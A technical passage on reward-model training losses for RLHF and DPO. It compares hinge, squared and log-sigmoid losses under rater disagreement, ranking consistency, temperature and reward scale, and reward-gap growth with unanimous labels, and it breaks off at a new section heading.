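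Xie and colleagues correct for this by dividing each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' representations, measured relative to a running average of that distance. This improved results on RewardBench's reasoning category by more than 5% in some cases. The problem affects every loss computed from Δ, not only the log-sigmoid.

### Side by side with the hinge and squared losses

The table uses a margin of 1 for the hinge loss and a target of 1 for the squared loss.

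| Gap Δ | Hinge: loss | Hinge: slope | Squared: loss | Squared: slope | Log-sigmoid: loss | Log-sigmoid: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 6 | −1 | 36 | −12 | 5.007 | −0.993 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 | 4 | −4 | 1.313 | −0.731 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0.693 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 to 0 (kink) | 0 | 0 | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 16 | +8 | 0.007 | −0.007 |

Burges and colleagues expected their loss to be "more robust than a quadratic cost" when labels are noisy, because it becomes linear for large errors. The table supports them, but the hinge loss is linear there too, and its slope on a badly misranked pair is almost the same as the log-sigmoid's. A bounded slope is therefore a reason to avoid squared error on the gap, but not to choose the log-sigmoid over the hinge.

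The hinge and log-sigmoid losses differ most for pairs whose score gap is near or beyond the margin. The hinge loss keeps its full gradient up to the margin and has zero gradient beyond it. The log-sigmoid loss has half its maximum gradient when the scores are equal, and the gradient shrinks gradually as the preferred response's lead grows. It never reaches zero, so the gap can keep growing if every label for a pair agrees.

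The log-sigmoid is also a smoothed version of the perceptron loss:

log(1 + e^(−Δ)) = max(0, −Δ) + log(1 + e^(−|Δ|))

The second term is 0.69 at a gap of zero and only 0.007 at a gap of 5 in either direction. It smooths the corner of the perceptron loss and fixes that loss's main fault, because a reward model that scores every response 0 now has a loss of 0.69 and a slope of −0.5 on every pair. An average loss close to 0.69 is therefore normal early in training, but if it stays there, the model has learned little.

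Choosing the logistic distribution over Thurstone's normal one matters more here than in Bradley's taste tests. The two models fit ordinary data almost equally well but can give a wrong label very different amounts of influence. The normal distribution has thinner tails, which make an extreme upset much less likely, so the scores have to move further to accommodate one. Under a standard normal curve, the negative log-likelihood has a slope of about −5.2 at a gap of −5, and it keeps getting steeper as the ranking gets worse.

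### Computing the loss safely

A program that calculates the sigmoid and then takes its logarithm can fail on extreme gaps. At Δ = −100, it has to calculate e^100, which is too large for a standard 32-bit format. The program treats the result as infinity, so the sigmoid becomes 0 and the loss becomes infinite instead of about 100. In 16-bit half precision, the same failure starts at about Δ = −11.

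The formula for the smoothed perceptron loss avoids this problem because the only exponential it computes is e^(−|Δ|), which lies between 0 and 1. At Δ = −100, the formula's first term is 100 and its second is practically zero.

Large positive gaps cause a smaller error. At Δ = 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + e^(−20) to 1, so its logarithm is 0 instead of about 0.000000002. The log1p function in numerical libraries calculates log(1 + z) accurately for very small z. The code in Lambert's textbook passes the score difference directly to PyTorch's logsigmoid function, which handles both cases.

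### The unit of reward

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means the odds that people will choose the higher-scoring response are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. A gap of 2 corresponds to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, converts one point of reward into about 174 points on the Elo scale, a similar scale used in chess.

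With the log-sigmoid loss, the scale of rewards therefore depends on how often people disagree, while with the hinge and squared losses the developer sets it by choosing the margin or the target. Aditya overlooks this in objecting to squared error on the grounds that the scale of rewards can be arbitrary. If eight raters in ten choose the Ramaphosa answer, the model gives the two answers a reward gap of log 4, or 1.39. If clearer instructions raised the share to nine in ten, the gap would be log 9, or 2.20, although neither answer had changed.

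InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two people who each independently choose the first response with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If every pair were equally contested, this rate would mean that p was about 0.84, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.6 under the Bradley–Terry model. In practice, some pairs are close to even and others almost unanimous, so the gaps vary around roughly this value.

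Reinforcement learning magnifies a change of scale. With a KL coefficient β of 0.5, the gap of 1.39 multiplies the policy's odds of giving the Ramaphosa answer rather than the Zuma answer by 16, and the gap of 2.20 multiplies them by 81. A β that worked with one group of raters may therefore be too low or too high for another. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that responses written by labellers averaged zero, but this shift leaves the scale of the rewards unchanged.

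### Temperature

The standard loss assumes a fixed level of noise in people's choices. A more general version divides the gap by a temperature T:

p = σ(Δ/T)

At a reward gap of 1, a careful rater with a temperature of T = 0.5 chooses the better response 88% of the time, while a careless one with T = 2 chooses it 62% of the time. The standard loss sets T to 1.

Choices alone cannot separate the temperature from the scale of the scores, because doubling both leaves every probability the same. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains this for rewards that are weighted sums of several qualities, and resolves the ambiguity by requiring the weights to add up to one. The temperature can then measure how consistently a person chooses, separately from what that person values.

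An ordinary reward model has no such constraint, so in principle its scores simply double if the developer trains it with T = 2. In a real training run, the temperature also changes the slope, which becomes −σ(−Δ/T)/T. A new model with gaps near zero has a slope of −0.5 at T = 1 and −5 at T = 0.1. Multiplying the loss by T removes this difference in step size and leaves the change in shape:

T · log(1 + e^(−Δ/T))

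As the temperature T approaches zero, this loss becomes the perceptron loss, with its sharp corner. When T is very large compared with the score gaps, the loss is almost a straight line with a slope of −0.5, half that of the linear loss. So if weight decay or a short training run limits the scores, the temperature affects what the model learns, much as the margin does for the hinge loss. In DPO, the coefficient β multiplies the difference between the two log-ratios inside the sigmoid, so it acts as 1/T.

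Developers can also adjust the temperature after training by choosing the value that best predicts held-out choices. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does this for language models that act as judges, with a multiplier in place of 1/T. The resulting probabilities were close to the observed frequencies on LMArena 140K, a large set of human comparisons of chatbots. On a second dataset, ComparIA, this was true for five of the seven judges. A single temperature can't change which response scores higher, or fix a reward model that is overconfident about some kinds of pairs and underconfident about others.

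## What each loss learns when people disagree

If eight in ten raters prefer the Ramaphosa answer to the Zuma answer, no pair of scores can agree with every label. Labels favoring the Ramaphosa answer push its score up relative to the Zuma answer's, and the other labels push it down. With enough labels, training settles at the score gap where these pushes cancel, and that gap depends on the loss.

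To find it, fix the order of the two responses, so that Δ is the first score minus the second whichever response a rater picks. If a share p of raters prefers the first response, the expected value of a loss ℓ is

p · ℓ(Δ) + (1 − p) · ℓ(−Δ)

### The best gap for a single pair

For the hinge loss with margin m, the earlier result for a label of 0.75 holds for a majority of any size. If most raters prefer the first response, the loss decreases with slope 1 − 2p as the gap goes from −m to m, then increases because only the minority's labels still contribute. The best gap is therefore m, or −m if the majority prefers the second response. If raters split evenly, every gap from −m to m is equally good.

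For the squared loss with a target of 1, the derivative is

2p(Δ − 1) + 2(1 − p)(Δ + 1) = 2[Δ − (2p − 1)]

which is zero at Δ = 2p − 1. A target of m multiplies this gap by m.

For the log-sigmoid loss, the derivative is

−p(1 − σ(Δ)) + (1 − p)σ(Δ) = σ(Δ) − p

The expected log-sigmoid loss is lowest when the predicted probability σ(Δ) equals p, so the best gap Δ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). *Differential Voting* (2026) derives the same result with a temperature, which multiplies the log-odds.

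| Best gap | p = 0.55 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, margin 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared, target 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.20 | 1.10 | 4.60 |

All three losses rank the majority's favourite first. The squared loss also preserves the strength of the preference, since p can be calculated from the gap as (1 + Δ)/2. But it compresses the difference between strong and near-unanimous preferences. As p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the squared loss's best gap rises only from 0.80 to 0.98, while the log-odds rise from 2.20 to 4.60. The squared hinge has the same best gaps as the squared loss, because none of them exceeds 1.

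In reinforcement learning with a KL coefficient β of 0.5, training on the hinge-loss reward multiplies the policy's odds of the favourite by 7.4 in all three cases, so a 55–45 split has the same effect as near-unanimity. The odds are multiplied by 1.2, 2.7 and 7.1 with the squared loss, and by 1.5, 9 and 9,801 with the log-sigmoid. A developer can rescale the scores or change β, but no single factor turns one row of the table into another.

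### Three responses and one score each

A reward model gives each response only one score, so it can't fit the gap for each pair separately. Suppose raters choose between responses A, B and C exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with A's true score 1.0 above B's and B's 0.2 above C's. They compare all three pairs equally often.

| Pair | True gap | Share preferring the first | Best hinge gap for the pair alone | Best squared gap for the pair alone |
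|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 73.1% | 1 | 0.462 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 55.0% | 1 | 0.100 |
| A and C | 1.2 | 76.9% | 1 | 0.537 |

Whatever the scores, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. The log-odds already add up in this way, so the log-sigmoid can fit all three pairs at once. The best gaps for the other two losses don't add up, and training has to compromise:

| Loss | A above B | B above C |
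|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Squared, target 1 | 0.454 | 0.091 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared loss shrinks both gaps by about the same factor, so their ratio stays close to the true ratio of five to one. The hinge loss gives B and C the same reward, although 55% of raters prefer B.

At the tie, A scores one point above both B and C. Lowering C slightly reduces the expected loss on comparisons of B with C by 0.10 per point, because 55% of raters prefer B and 45% prefer C. But it also widens the gap between A and C beyond the margin, where the 76.9% who prefer A no longer affect the loss and the 23.1% who prefer C raise it by 0.23 per point. Raising B instead gives the same reduction of 0.10, but it brings B within the margin of A, which raises the loss by 0.46 per point. The tie is therefore the best solution, and changing the margin only rescales the scores.

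### Average win rates

The squared-loss scores have a simple meaning if both responses in every comparison come independently from the same pool. Setting the derivative to zero for response i gives

s_i − (average score in the pool) = 2 · (average win rate of i) − 1

where the average win rate is the share of comparisons that the response would win against a random member of the pool, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. In the example, A wins 66.7% on average and B wins 44.0%. Twice the difference is 0.454, the gap in the table. Tang and colleagues point out that this result holds up to a constant whether or not people follow the Bradley–Terry model.

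If raters compare all pairs equally often, the log-sigmoid loss also ranks responses by average win rate. At its minimum, each response's total predicted wins equal its total recorded wins. A higher score means more predicted wins against the same opponents, so the order of the scores must match the order of the win rates. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proves that the average win rates determine the scores when training includes a penalty on the size of the scores. It also relates this ranking to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower.

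When every pair of responses is compared equally often, the squared-error and log-sigmoid losses always rank the responses in the same order and differ only in the distances between scores. The rankings can differ when responses are compared against different opponents.

### When responses face different opponents

Most responses appear in so few comparisons that two of them may have no opponent in common. In an extreme case, raters compare four responses in only three pairs: A with X, B with Y, and Y with X. The true gaps are 5, 2 and 2, respectively, with the first response in each pair better, so A is 5 above X and B is 4 above X.

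| Loss | A above X | B above X | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 5 | 4 | A |
| Squared, target 1 | 0.987 | 1.523 | B |
| Hinge, margin 1 | 1 | 2 | B |

The three pairs form a chain with no loops, so each loss can give every pair its best gap. The squared loss can't put A more than 1 above X, even though 99.3% of raters prefer A. B is two steps above X, each with 88.1% agreement and a gap of 0.762, so the squared loss puts B 1.524 above X and ranks it above A. Under the hinge loss, only the number of steps matters, so B also ranks above A. More labels would not correct either ranking, because these scores already assume an unlimited number of labels.

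A loss orders every such chain correctly only if its best gap is proportional to the true gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-sigmoid loss meets this condition, and so does the exponential loss, e^(−Δ), whose best gap is half the log-odds.

But the log-sigmoid can fail in the same way if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose they follow Thurstone's normal model, with A scoring 2.7 above X, B 1.5 above Y, and Y 1.5 above X. B should now rank first, at 3.0 above X to A's 2.7. The log-sigmoid ranks A first, putting it 5.66 above X and B only 5.27. People agree 99.7% of the time that A beats X, and 93.3% of the time on each of the other two pairs. The ranking changes because the ratio between the score gaps implied by those two rates is larger under Bradley–Terry than under Thurstone's model.

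In a neural reward model, the scores of different responses are linked by shared weights as well as shared opponents, so real errors may be smaller or larger than in these chains. The examples still show that a loss can rank each pair correctly when the pair is taken alone but produce the wrong overall order.

### Where the kink matters

The tie between B and C is an instance of a general result about the hinge loss. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, study data in which each item is either good or bad. The AUC, short for area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random good item scores higher than a random bad one, with ties counting as half. Each item has some probability η of being good. If exactly one of two items is good, the odds that it is the first are

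[η₁/(1 − η₁)] / [η₂/(1 − η₂)]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with η/(1 − η) as the strength of each item. Maximising the AUC is therefore a form of preference learning in which the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly.

Gao and Zhou distinguish calibration from consistency. A loss is calibrated if, on any single pair, every score gap that fails to put the better item first has a higher expected loss than the best gap. Consistency is stronger because it concerns the average loss over all pairs. The two properties are equivalent in ordinary classification but not in ranking, where an item's score is used in every pair that contains it. Gao and Zhou prove that the hinge loss is calibrated but inconsistent for ranking.

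The proof uses three items, and its conditions hold, for example, when η = 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70. The hinge loss is then lowest when the first two items tie and the third scores one point higher, so minimizing the loss doesn't minimize the ranking error. The perceptron loss fails even the single-pair test because its kink is at a gap of zero.

Gao and Zhou also prove that a loss is consistent with AUC if it is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The log-sigmoid, the exponential loss and the squared hinge all qualify. The hinge loss meets every condition except differentiability, so the guarantee does not cover it, even though its kink causes no trouble for gradient descent.

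The argument for smooth losses is by contradiction. Suppose the better of two items scored no higher than the other at the minimum, where the pushes on each score must cancel. Every comparison with a third item would push the better item up at least as hard as the other, and the comparison between the two would push the better item up and the other down, so the pushes could not cancel for both. This argument works only if each pair has a single slope. A pair exactly at the kink has a range of slopes, which can balance unequal pushes from other pairs. In the three-response example, the pairs A–B and A–C are both at the kink.

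Rounding the hinge loss's corner restores consistency, however slight the rounding. Gao and Zhou replace the corner with a short curve that runs from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the three-response example gives gaps of 0.999 between A and B and 0.067 between B and C, so B now ranks above C. But the second gap shrinks in proportion to ε, so with very slight rounding the order is right in theory but the gap is too small to be reliable given noise in practice.

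The same argument applies to preference data if raters compare all pairs equally often and the better of two responses also does at least as well against every third response. The Bradley–Terry model guarantees the second condition but not the first. In the chain example, the squared hinge gives the same scores as the squared loss and reverses the order of A and B, even though it is consistent with AUC.

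For good-or-bad labels, developers may not need pairs. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, consider a model that learns to classify single items with the logistic loss. If the model can give any item any score, its excess loss on pairs is at most twice its excess loss on single items. They report negative results for the hinge loss. The score that minimizes expected hinge loss on a single item is +1 or −1, so two items that are both probably good get the same score and can't be ranked.

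### What holds for squared error

Gao and Zhou's main condition doesn't cover the plain squared loss, which rises again once the gap exceeds the target. They cover it only when each item is certainly good or certainly bad. In that case, minimizing the hinge loss also minimizes the ranking error, since the excess ranking error is no larger than the excess loss.

*One-Pass AUC Optimization* (2013) states that the squared loss is consistent with AUC in general and uses it partly for that reason. The squared loss also saves memory. For a linear model, the algorithm stores only averages and products of the features, so it can read the data once and discard each example.

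A direct calculation supports the consistency claim. Setting the derivative to zero makes each item's score a ratio of two linear functions of η. At the minimum, the average score gap between good and bad items can't exceed 1, so the ratio always rises with η.

This guarantee depends on comparing good and bad items drawn from the whole pool. Without such comparisons, squared error can reverse a ranking even when raters agree completely. Suppose everyone ranks the four responses in the chain example A, B, Y, X. A hundred raters compare each of the original three pairs, and one rater compares A with B. Minimizing squared error puts A 1.02 above X but B 1.96 above X, because bringing A ahead of B would move the other gaps too far from their target of 1. The hinge and log-sigmoid losses avoid this reversal because they can approach zero on these labels only by ranking all four pairs correctly.

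### A low loss compared with what?

Two papers from 2026 reach apparently opposite conclusions about whether a low log-sigmoid loss ensures accurate rankings. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that it does. Their result covers any function that predicts a preference from a prompt and two responses, including a reward gap:

lost accuracy ≤ √2 · √(excess loss)

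The lost accuracy is how far the model's pairwise accuracy falls short of the best possible. The excess loss is the model's average loss minus the lowest average that any function could reach. With an excess loss of 0.02, the lost accuracy can be as much as 20 percentage points. To guarantee that it is no more than one point, the excess loss has to be 0.00005 or less.

To prove the bound, let q be the model's predicted probability and p the true one. If the model ranks a pair wrongly, p and q lie on opposite sides of one half, so the accuracy lost on that pair, |2p − 1|, is at most 2|p − q|. The excess log-sigmoid loss on the pair is the KL divergence between p and q, and by Pinsker's inequality |p − q| is at most the square root of half that divergence. Averaging over pairs gives the bound. Gao and Zhou prove a similar bound for AUC, with 2 in place of √2.

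*Mind the Gap* proves that no standard loss has a useful guarantee for the kind of model that developers train. The proof covers classes of models that are equicontinuous in an unusually weak sense, meaning that for any ε > 0 there are two different responses that every model in the class scores less than ε apart. For a neural network, near-synonyms are the natural example. For any single pair of responses, the class must also contain a model that ranks them correctly, and it must include the model that scores everything 0.

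Suppose all the data consist of one such pair, every rater prefers the same response, and no model in the class can produce a gap larger than 0.01. A model that scores everything 0 has a log-sigmoid loss of 0.693, only 0.005 more than the best model in the class, which has a loss of 0.688. The zero model may still have a ranking error of 100%, because the proof breaks ties in favour of the wrong response. The example doesn't depend on this rule, since a model with a tiny gap in the wrong direction has almost the same loss. As the limit on the gap shrinks to zero, the excess loss also approaches zero, but the ranking error stays at 100%.

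The two theorems measure excess loss from different baselines. *Mind the Gap* compares the model with the best one in its class. Wills and colleagues compare it with the best of all possible functions, which could widen the gap on this pair without limit and bring the loss toward zero. By their measure, the zero model's excess is 0.693, which gives a bound of 1.18 on lost accuracy. This bound is true but uninformative, since accuracy can't fall by more than 1. A model's loss can therefore be close to the lowest its architecture allows and still be far above the level that would ensure a good ranking.

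Like the average hinge loss, the average log-sigmoid loss also bounds the ranking error directly, with 0.693 in place of the margin. This bound is useful when raters agree. But when only eight raters in ten agree on each pair, even perfect predictions leave an average loss of 0.50, and the bound allows an error rate of up to 72%. To use Wills and colleagues' sharper bound, a developer has to estimate how much of the loss comes from disagreement.

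The negative theorem is also about the worst case. The useful guarantee it rules out would have to hold for every possible dataset, including one made up entirely of near-synonyms that people rank unanimously. *Mind the Gap* gives an exception for finite datasets. If the labels are unanimous and consistent, and the model can rank every pair correctly and scale up its scores, then driving the log-sigmoid loss to zero brings the ranking error to zero.

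### Does a margin rescue the near-synonyms?

*Mind the Gap* proposes a margin as the remedy and calls it necessary for consistency. But a margin does not help with the pair used in the proof. With a hinge loss and a margin of 1, the zero model has a loss of 1 and the best model in the class has a loss of 0.99. The zero model's excess loss is 0.01, and it is still 0.01 with a margin of 10.

The paper's own bound leads to the same conclusion. For a loss Φ shifted by a margin γ, the bound on the ranking error has an extra term called the margin approximation gap. If every rater agrees and K is the largest gap that any model in the class can produce on this pair, the term equals

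Φ(K − γ) / Φ(−γ)

This term is the lowest loss the class can reach, divided by the loss for a tie. With K = 0.01 and γ = 1, it is 0.99 for the hinge and 0.994 for the log-sigmoid. The bound therefore allows an error rate of about 99% even after perfect training. Cubing the hinge reduces the term only to 0.97. For any fixed margin and any of these losses, the term approaches 1 as K approaches zero.

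A stricter condition, that every model in the class separates every pair by at least γ, excludes the problem. *Mind the Gap* proves a useful bound for such classes but notes that continuous networks can hardly meet the condition. If the prompts form a connected space and a network scores one response higher on some prompts and the other higher on others, its score gap must be zero somewhere in between.

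Margins that shrink for similar responses don't provide the missing guarantee either, although choosing the worse of two near-synonyms does little harm.

### Preferences that no score fits

So far, a single score per response could represent most of the preferences. Groups of people often have preferences that no such score fits, even when each person is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

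As in the earlier cycle of voters' choices, the squared and log-sigmoid losses both give all three responses the same score. The hinge loss with a margin of 1 is at its minimum for any scores within one point of each other, so the final order depends on where training started. The most accurate ranking agrees with 56% of choices, while a model that reads both responses together could agree with 67%.

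Wills and colleagues measure this kind of misfit with the curl, an idea they take from the work on HodgeRank. If f(A, B) is the log-odds that people prefer A to B, the curl of a triangle is

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A)

Score differences around a triangle sum to zero, so the curl is zero whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds. In the cycle, the curl is 3 · log 2, or about 2.08. The triangle-curl is the average squared curl over random triples of responses. Wills and colleagues prove that it is zero if and only if the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model, provided no preference is unanimous.

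If a network is large enough, its excess log-sigmoid loss from misfit need not be more than 1/24 of the triangle-curl. For the cycle, with responses drawn at random from the three, that limit is 0.040 and the actual excess is 0.038. When the preference probabilities and the model's predictions both stay away from 0 and 1, the triangle-curl also sets a minimum excess that neither a larger network nor more data can reduce.

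A misfit doesn't require a cycle. Consider a mixed population:

| Share of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C |
| 35% | B, C, A |
| 5% | C, B, A |

Of the raters, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. The majority order is therefore A, B, C, but the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit these percentages exactly, because A's equal margins over B and C would imply that B and C are evenly matched. The curl is 2.94.

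If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the log-sigmoid loss puts B above A by 0.22 and the squared loss by 0.10. Both rank B higher because they follow average win rates, and B's wins over C outweigh its losses to A. The hinge loss ties A with B. A score could express the majority's order, which agrees with 72% of choices, but the log-sigmoid's order agrees with only 65%. The proof for smooth losses doesn't apply here because A beats B but does worse than B against C. Gao and Zhou note that Duchi and colleagues (2010) had already found the logistic loss inconsistent in a different setting, where each query comes with a graph of weighted preferences.

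*Differential Voting* makes the same distinction. The log-sigmoid follows the majority on each pair in a fixed context, but becomes a Borda-like rule when training combines many pairs and contexts. Ranking B first may be a reasonable compromise, since B's average position is 1.65 and A's is 1.80. The pool's influence is harder to justify. If the developer adds two near-copies of A and raters again compare all pairs equally often, A's average win rate overtakes B's and both losses now put A first, even though nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed.

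Wills and colleagues cite work by Gölz and colleagues on what is lost when the preferences of people who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model are merged into one ranking or policy. Tang and colleagues generally recommend a preference model that takes both responses as input, which can represent cyclic preferences and mixed populations. Such a model doesn't provide a single reward to maximise, so the policy may need a different goal, such as a Nash equilibrium, where no other policy beats it in more than half of their comparisons.

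## When one answer always wins: reward growth and its remedies

The best gaps worked out so far depend on many people having labelled each pair, but most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label. If eight raters in ten would choose the Ramaphosa answer but only one rater sees the pair, whichever answer that rater chooses gets a recorded share of 100%. Even with three raters, there is a 51% chance that all of them choose the Ramaphosa answer. When the labels are unanimous, the log-sigmoid loss has no finite best gap, because the log-odds of a 100% share are infinite.

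### How fast the gap grows

Suppose that one pair's gap can move freely from a start of zero, and that training takes very small steps. Under the log-sigmoid loss the gap rises at a speed equal to the magnitude of the slope:

dΔ/dt = 1/(1 + e^Δ)

Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Integrating gives

Δ + e^Δ = t + 1

Once the gap passes 3 or so, e^Δ makes up nearly all of the left side, so Δ is close to log t. Each tenfold increase in training time adds another 2.3. The other two losses stop at their targets:

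| Training time t | Log-sigmoid gap | Hinge gap, margin 1 | Squared gap, target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 1 | 1 |

Logarithmic growth in the reward gap Δ is harmless for best-of-N selection, but not for a policy optimized under a KL penalty. The best such policy multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by exp(Δ/β), which grows roughly as t^(1/β). With β at 0.5, the multiplier is about 9,300 at t = 100 and 100 million at t = 10,000. If eight in ten raters really prefer the winner, the Bradley–Terry gap is 1.39 and the multiplier should be only 16.

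### IPO's case against DPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues base their criticism of DPO on this growth. Raising the KL coefficient β from 0.5 to 5 would cut the multiplier at t = 10,000 from 100 million to about 6, but an infinite gap gives the losing response zero probability at any finite β. They trace the problem to the log-odds, which rise as much for a small change near certainty as for a large one near an even split. A rise in agreement from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the best gap, and so does a rise from 99% to about 99.3%.

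IPO uses the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. In the IPO paper's simplest example, the reference model gives two responses equal probability and everyone prefers the first. DPO's best policy always gives the first response, while IPO's gives it with probability σ(1/(2β)). That is 51% when β is 10, 62% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 0.1, so the penalty still keeps the policy close to the reference model when β is large.

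They also trained DPO and IPO on a toy dataset with three responses and one label for each pair, where the first response beats both others. After 18,000 steps, DPO had moved nearly all the probability to the first response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large. DPO also drives the probability of a response that never wins towards zero. When each response appears in only one comparison, half of them never win.

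Real training has limits on growth that the toy test lacks, such as early stopping, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves mention. With a step size of 0.1, a free gap needs about 1,000 updates to reach 4.6, but training for one or two passes through the data uses each pair only once or twice. Most of the growth in a pair's gap must therefore come from updates for other pairs.

Those other pairs can also limit the growth. In the toy test each response had its own adjustable number, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all responses. Suppose that 100 pairs look alike to a reward model, each with one clearer and one more detailed response, and that 80 labels favour the clearer response. Every pair is unanimous on its own, but if the model has to give all 100 the same gap, the log-sigmoid loss is lowest when that gap is log 4, or 1.39, just as if 100 raters had judged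 a single pair. The growth returns if the network is large enough, and trains for long enough, to memorise which 20 labels went the other way.

IPO's restraint on the policy is also limited. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that both DPO and IPO significantly lowered scores on HellaSwag, GSM8K and MATH, which test common sense and mathematics, after training on HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. IPO controls the odds between the two responses in a training pair, so the policy's answers to unrelated prompts can still change. A method with a separate term that kept the policy near the reference model maintained its scores.

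### Where the growth leads

Growth also affects which ranking a model ends up with. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear models on data that some set of weights can classify without error. For the log-sigmoid and similar losses, they proved that gradient descent produces weights of the form

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. For preference pairs, this is the ranking SVM solution with no slack. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the direction of the weights approaches that of ŵ. The log-sigmoid loss therefore leads to the ranking with the widest margin, even though it has no margin term or weight penalty.

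This happens because the slope for a well-separated pair is about −e^(−Δ). Late in training, the pairs with the smallest gaps, which are the support vectors, supply almost all of the gradient. In the earlier ranking SVM example, the solution had weights (0.8, 0.6) and gaps of 1, 1 and 3.6. If training minimises the sum of the three log-sigmoid losses, the weights at t = 10,000 are about (7.9, 6.0) and the gaps are about 9.7, 10.1 and 35.6.

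Dividing those gaps by 9.7 gives 1, 1.04 and 3.7, which are close to the ranking SVM's values. Rescaling the scores before reinforcement learning, as the Atari researchers did, can therefore remove the growth, but it can't restore the preference probabilities. The ranking SVM's gaps don't reflect those probabilities either.

Training approaches this direction extremely slowly. After t steps, the remaining distance shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that with a fixed step size, exponential tails like the log-sigmoid's give the best rate within a broad family of losses. Losses with heavier tails than those in the family do not lead to the widest margin.

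Soudry and colleagues also explain why the loss on held-out data can rise while the ranking improves. If a held-out pair is misranked, growing weights make its gap more negative and so increase its loss. When they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend using the error, not the loss, to decide when to stop training. This is sensible for a reward model that only selects the best of N responses. In reinforcement learning, however, the rising loss is a real warning, because the size of the wrong gaps also affects the policy.

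The theorem covers linear models and, under further conditions, networks where only one layer is trained. In a test by Soudry and colleagues, the Adam optimiser did not reach the widest-margin direction. The result is therefore more reliable for a reward model's last layer than for the whole network.

### Margins and weights

Developers have modified the log-sigmoid loss in several ways, not all of them meant to stop the growth. The table applies each version to a single free gap whose label never changes.

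| Version | Loss | Slope at Δ = 0, 2, 5 | Gap at t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(Δ) | −0.50, −0.12, −0.007 | 9.2 |
| Margin inside, m = 1 | −log σ(Δ − m) | −0.73, −0.27, −0.018 | 10.2 |
| Weight outside, m = 3 | −m log σ(Δ) | −1.50, −0.36, −0.020 | 10.3 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | −(1 − α) log σ(Δ) − α log σ(−Δ) | −0.40, −0.02, +0.09 | 2.2 |
| Graded label, z = 0.75 | −z log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ) | −0.25, +0.13, +0.24 | 1.1 |
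| Tie, z = 0.5 | The same, with z = 0.5 | 0, +0.38, +0.49 | 0 |

Xie and colleagues credit the margin inside the log-sigmoid to Meta's Llama 2 models. In their own tests, they set the margin m to the difference between the two responses' ratings. The slope at a gap of Δ becomes −σ(m − Δ), so a pair with a gap of 2 and a margin of 1 gets the same push as a pair with a gap of 1 and no margin. This margin adds m to the gap but leaves its logarithmic growth in place, whereas the hinge loss stops pushing once the gap reaches the margin.

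A margin inside the sigmoid also changes what the scores mean. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and every label has a margin of 1, the score gap that minimizes the loss rises from 1.39 to 2.15. Read as log-odds, that gap would imply 90% agreement instead of 80%. The benefit is that scores end up further apart for clear wins than for near-ties, provided the ratings are reliable.

A weight m outside the logarithm multiplies the loss's slope by m. For a single pair, this is the same as training m times as fast, so it adds log m to the reward gap late in training. If a pair's labels disagree but all have the same weight, the best gap is still the log-odds of those labels.

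*AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) combines an outside weight, based on the square root of the preference's strength, with a factor of (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. This "focal" factor reduces the influence of pairs that the model already predicts well. With γ at 2 and no other weight, the gap at t = 10,000 would be about 3.8 instead of 9.2. The gap would still grow without limit, but its late growth would be a third as fast. The paper's main comparison models use the same loss, so its accuracy gains come from changes to the network and do not show whether the weighting helps.

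### Targets short of certainty

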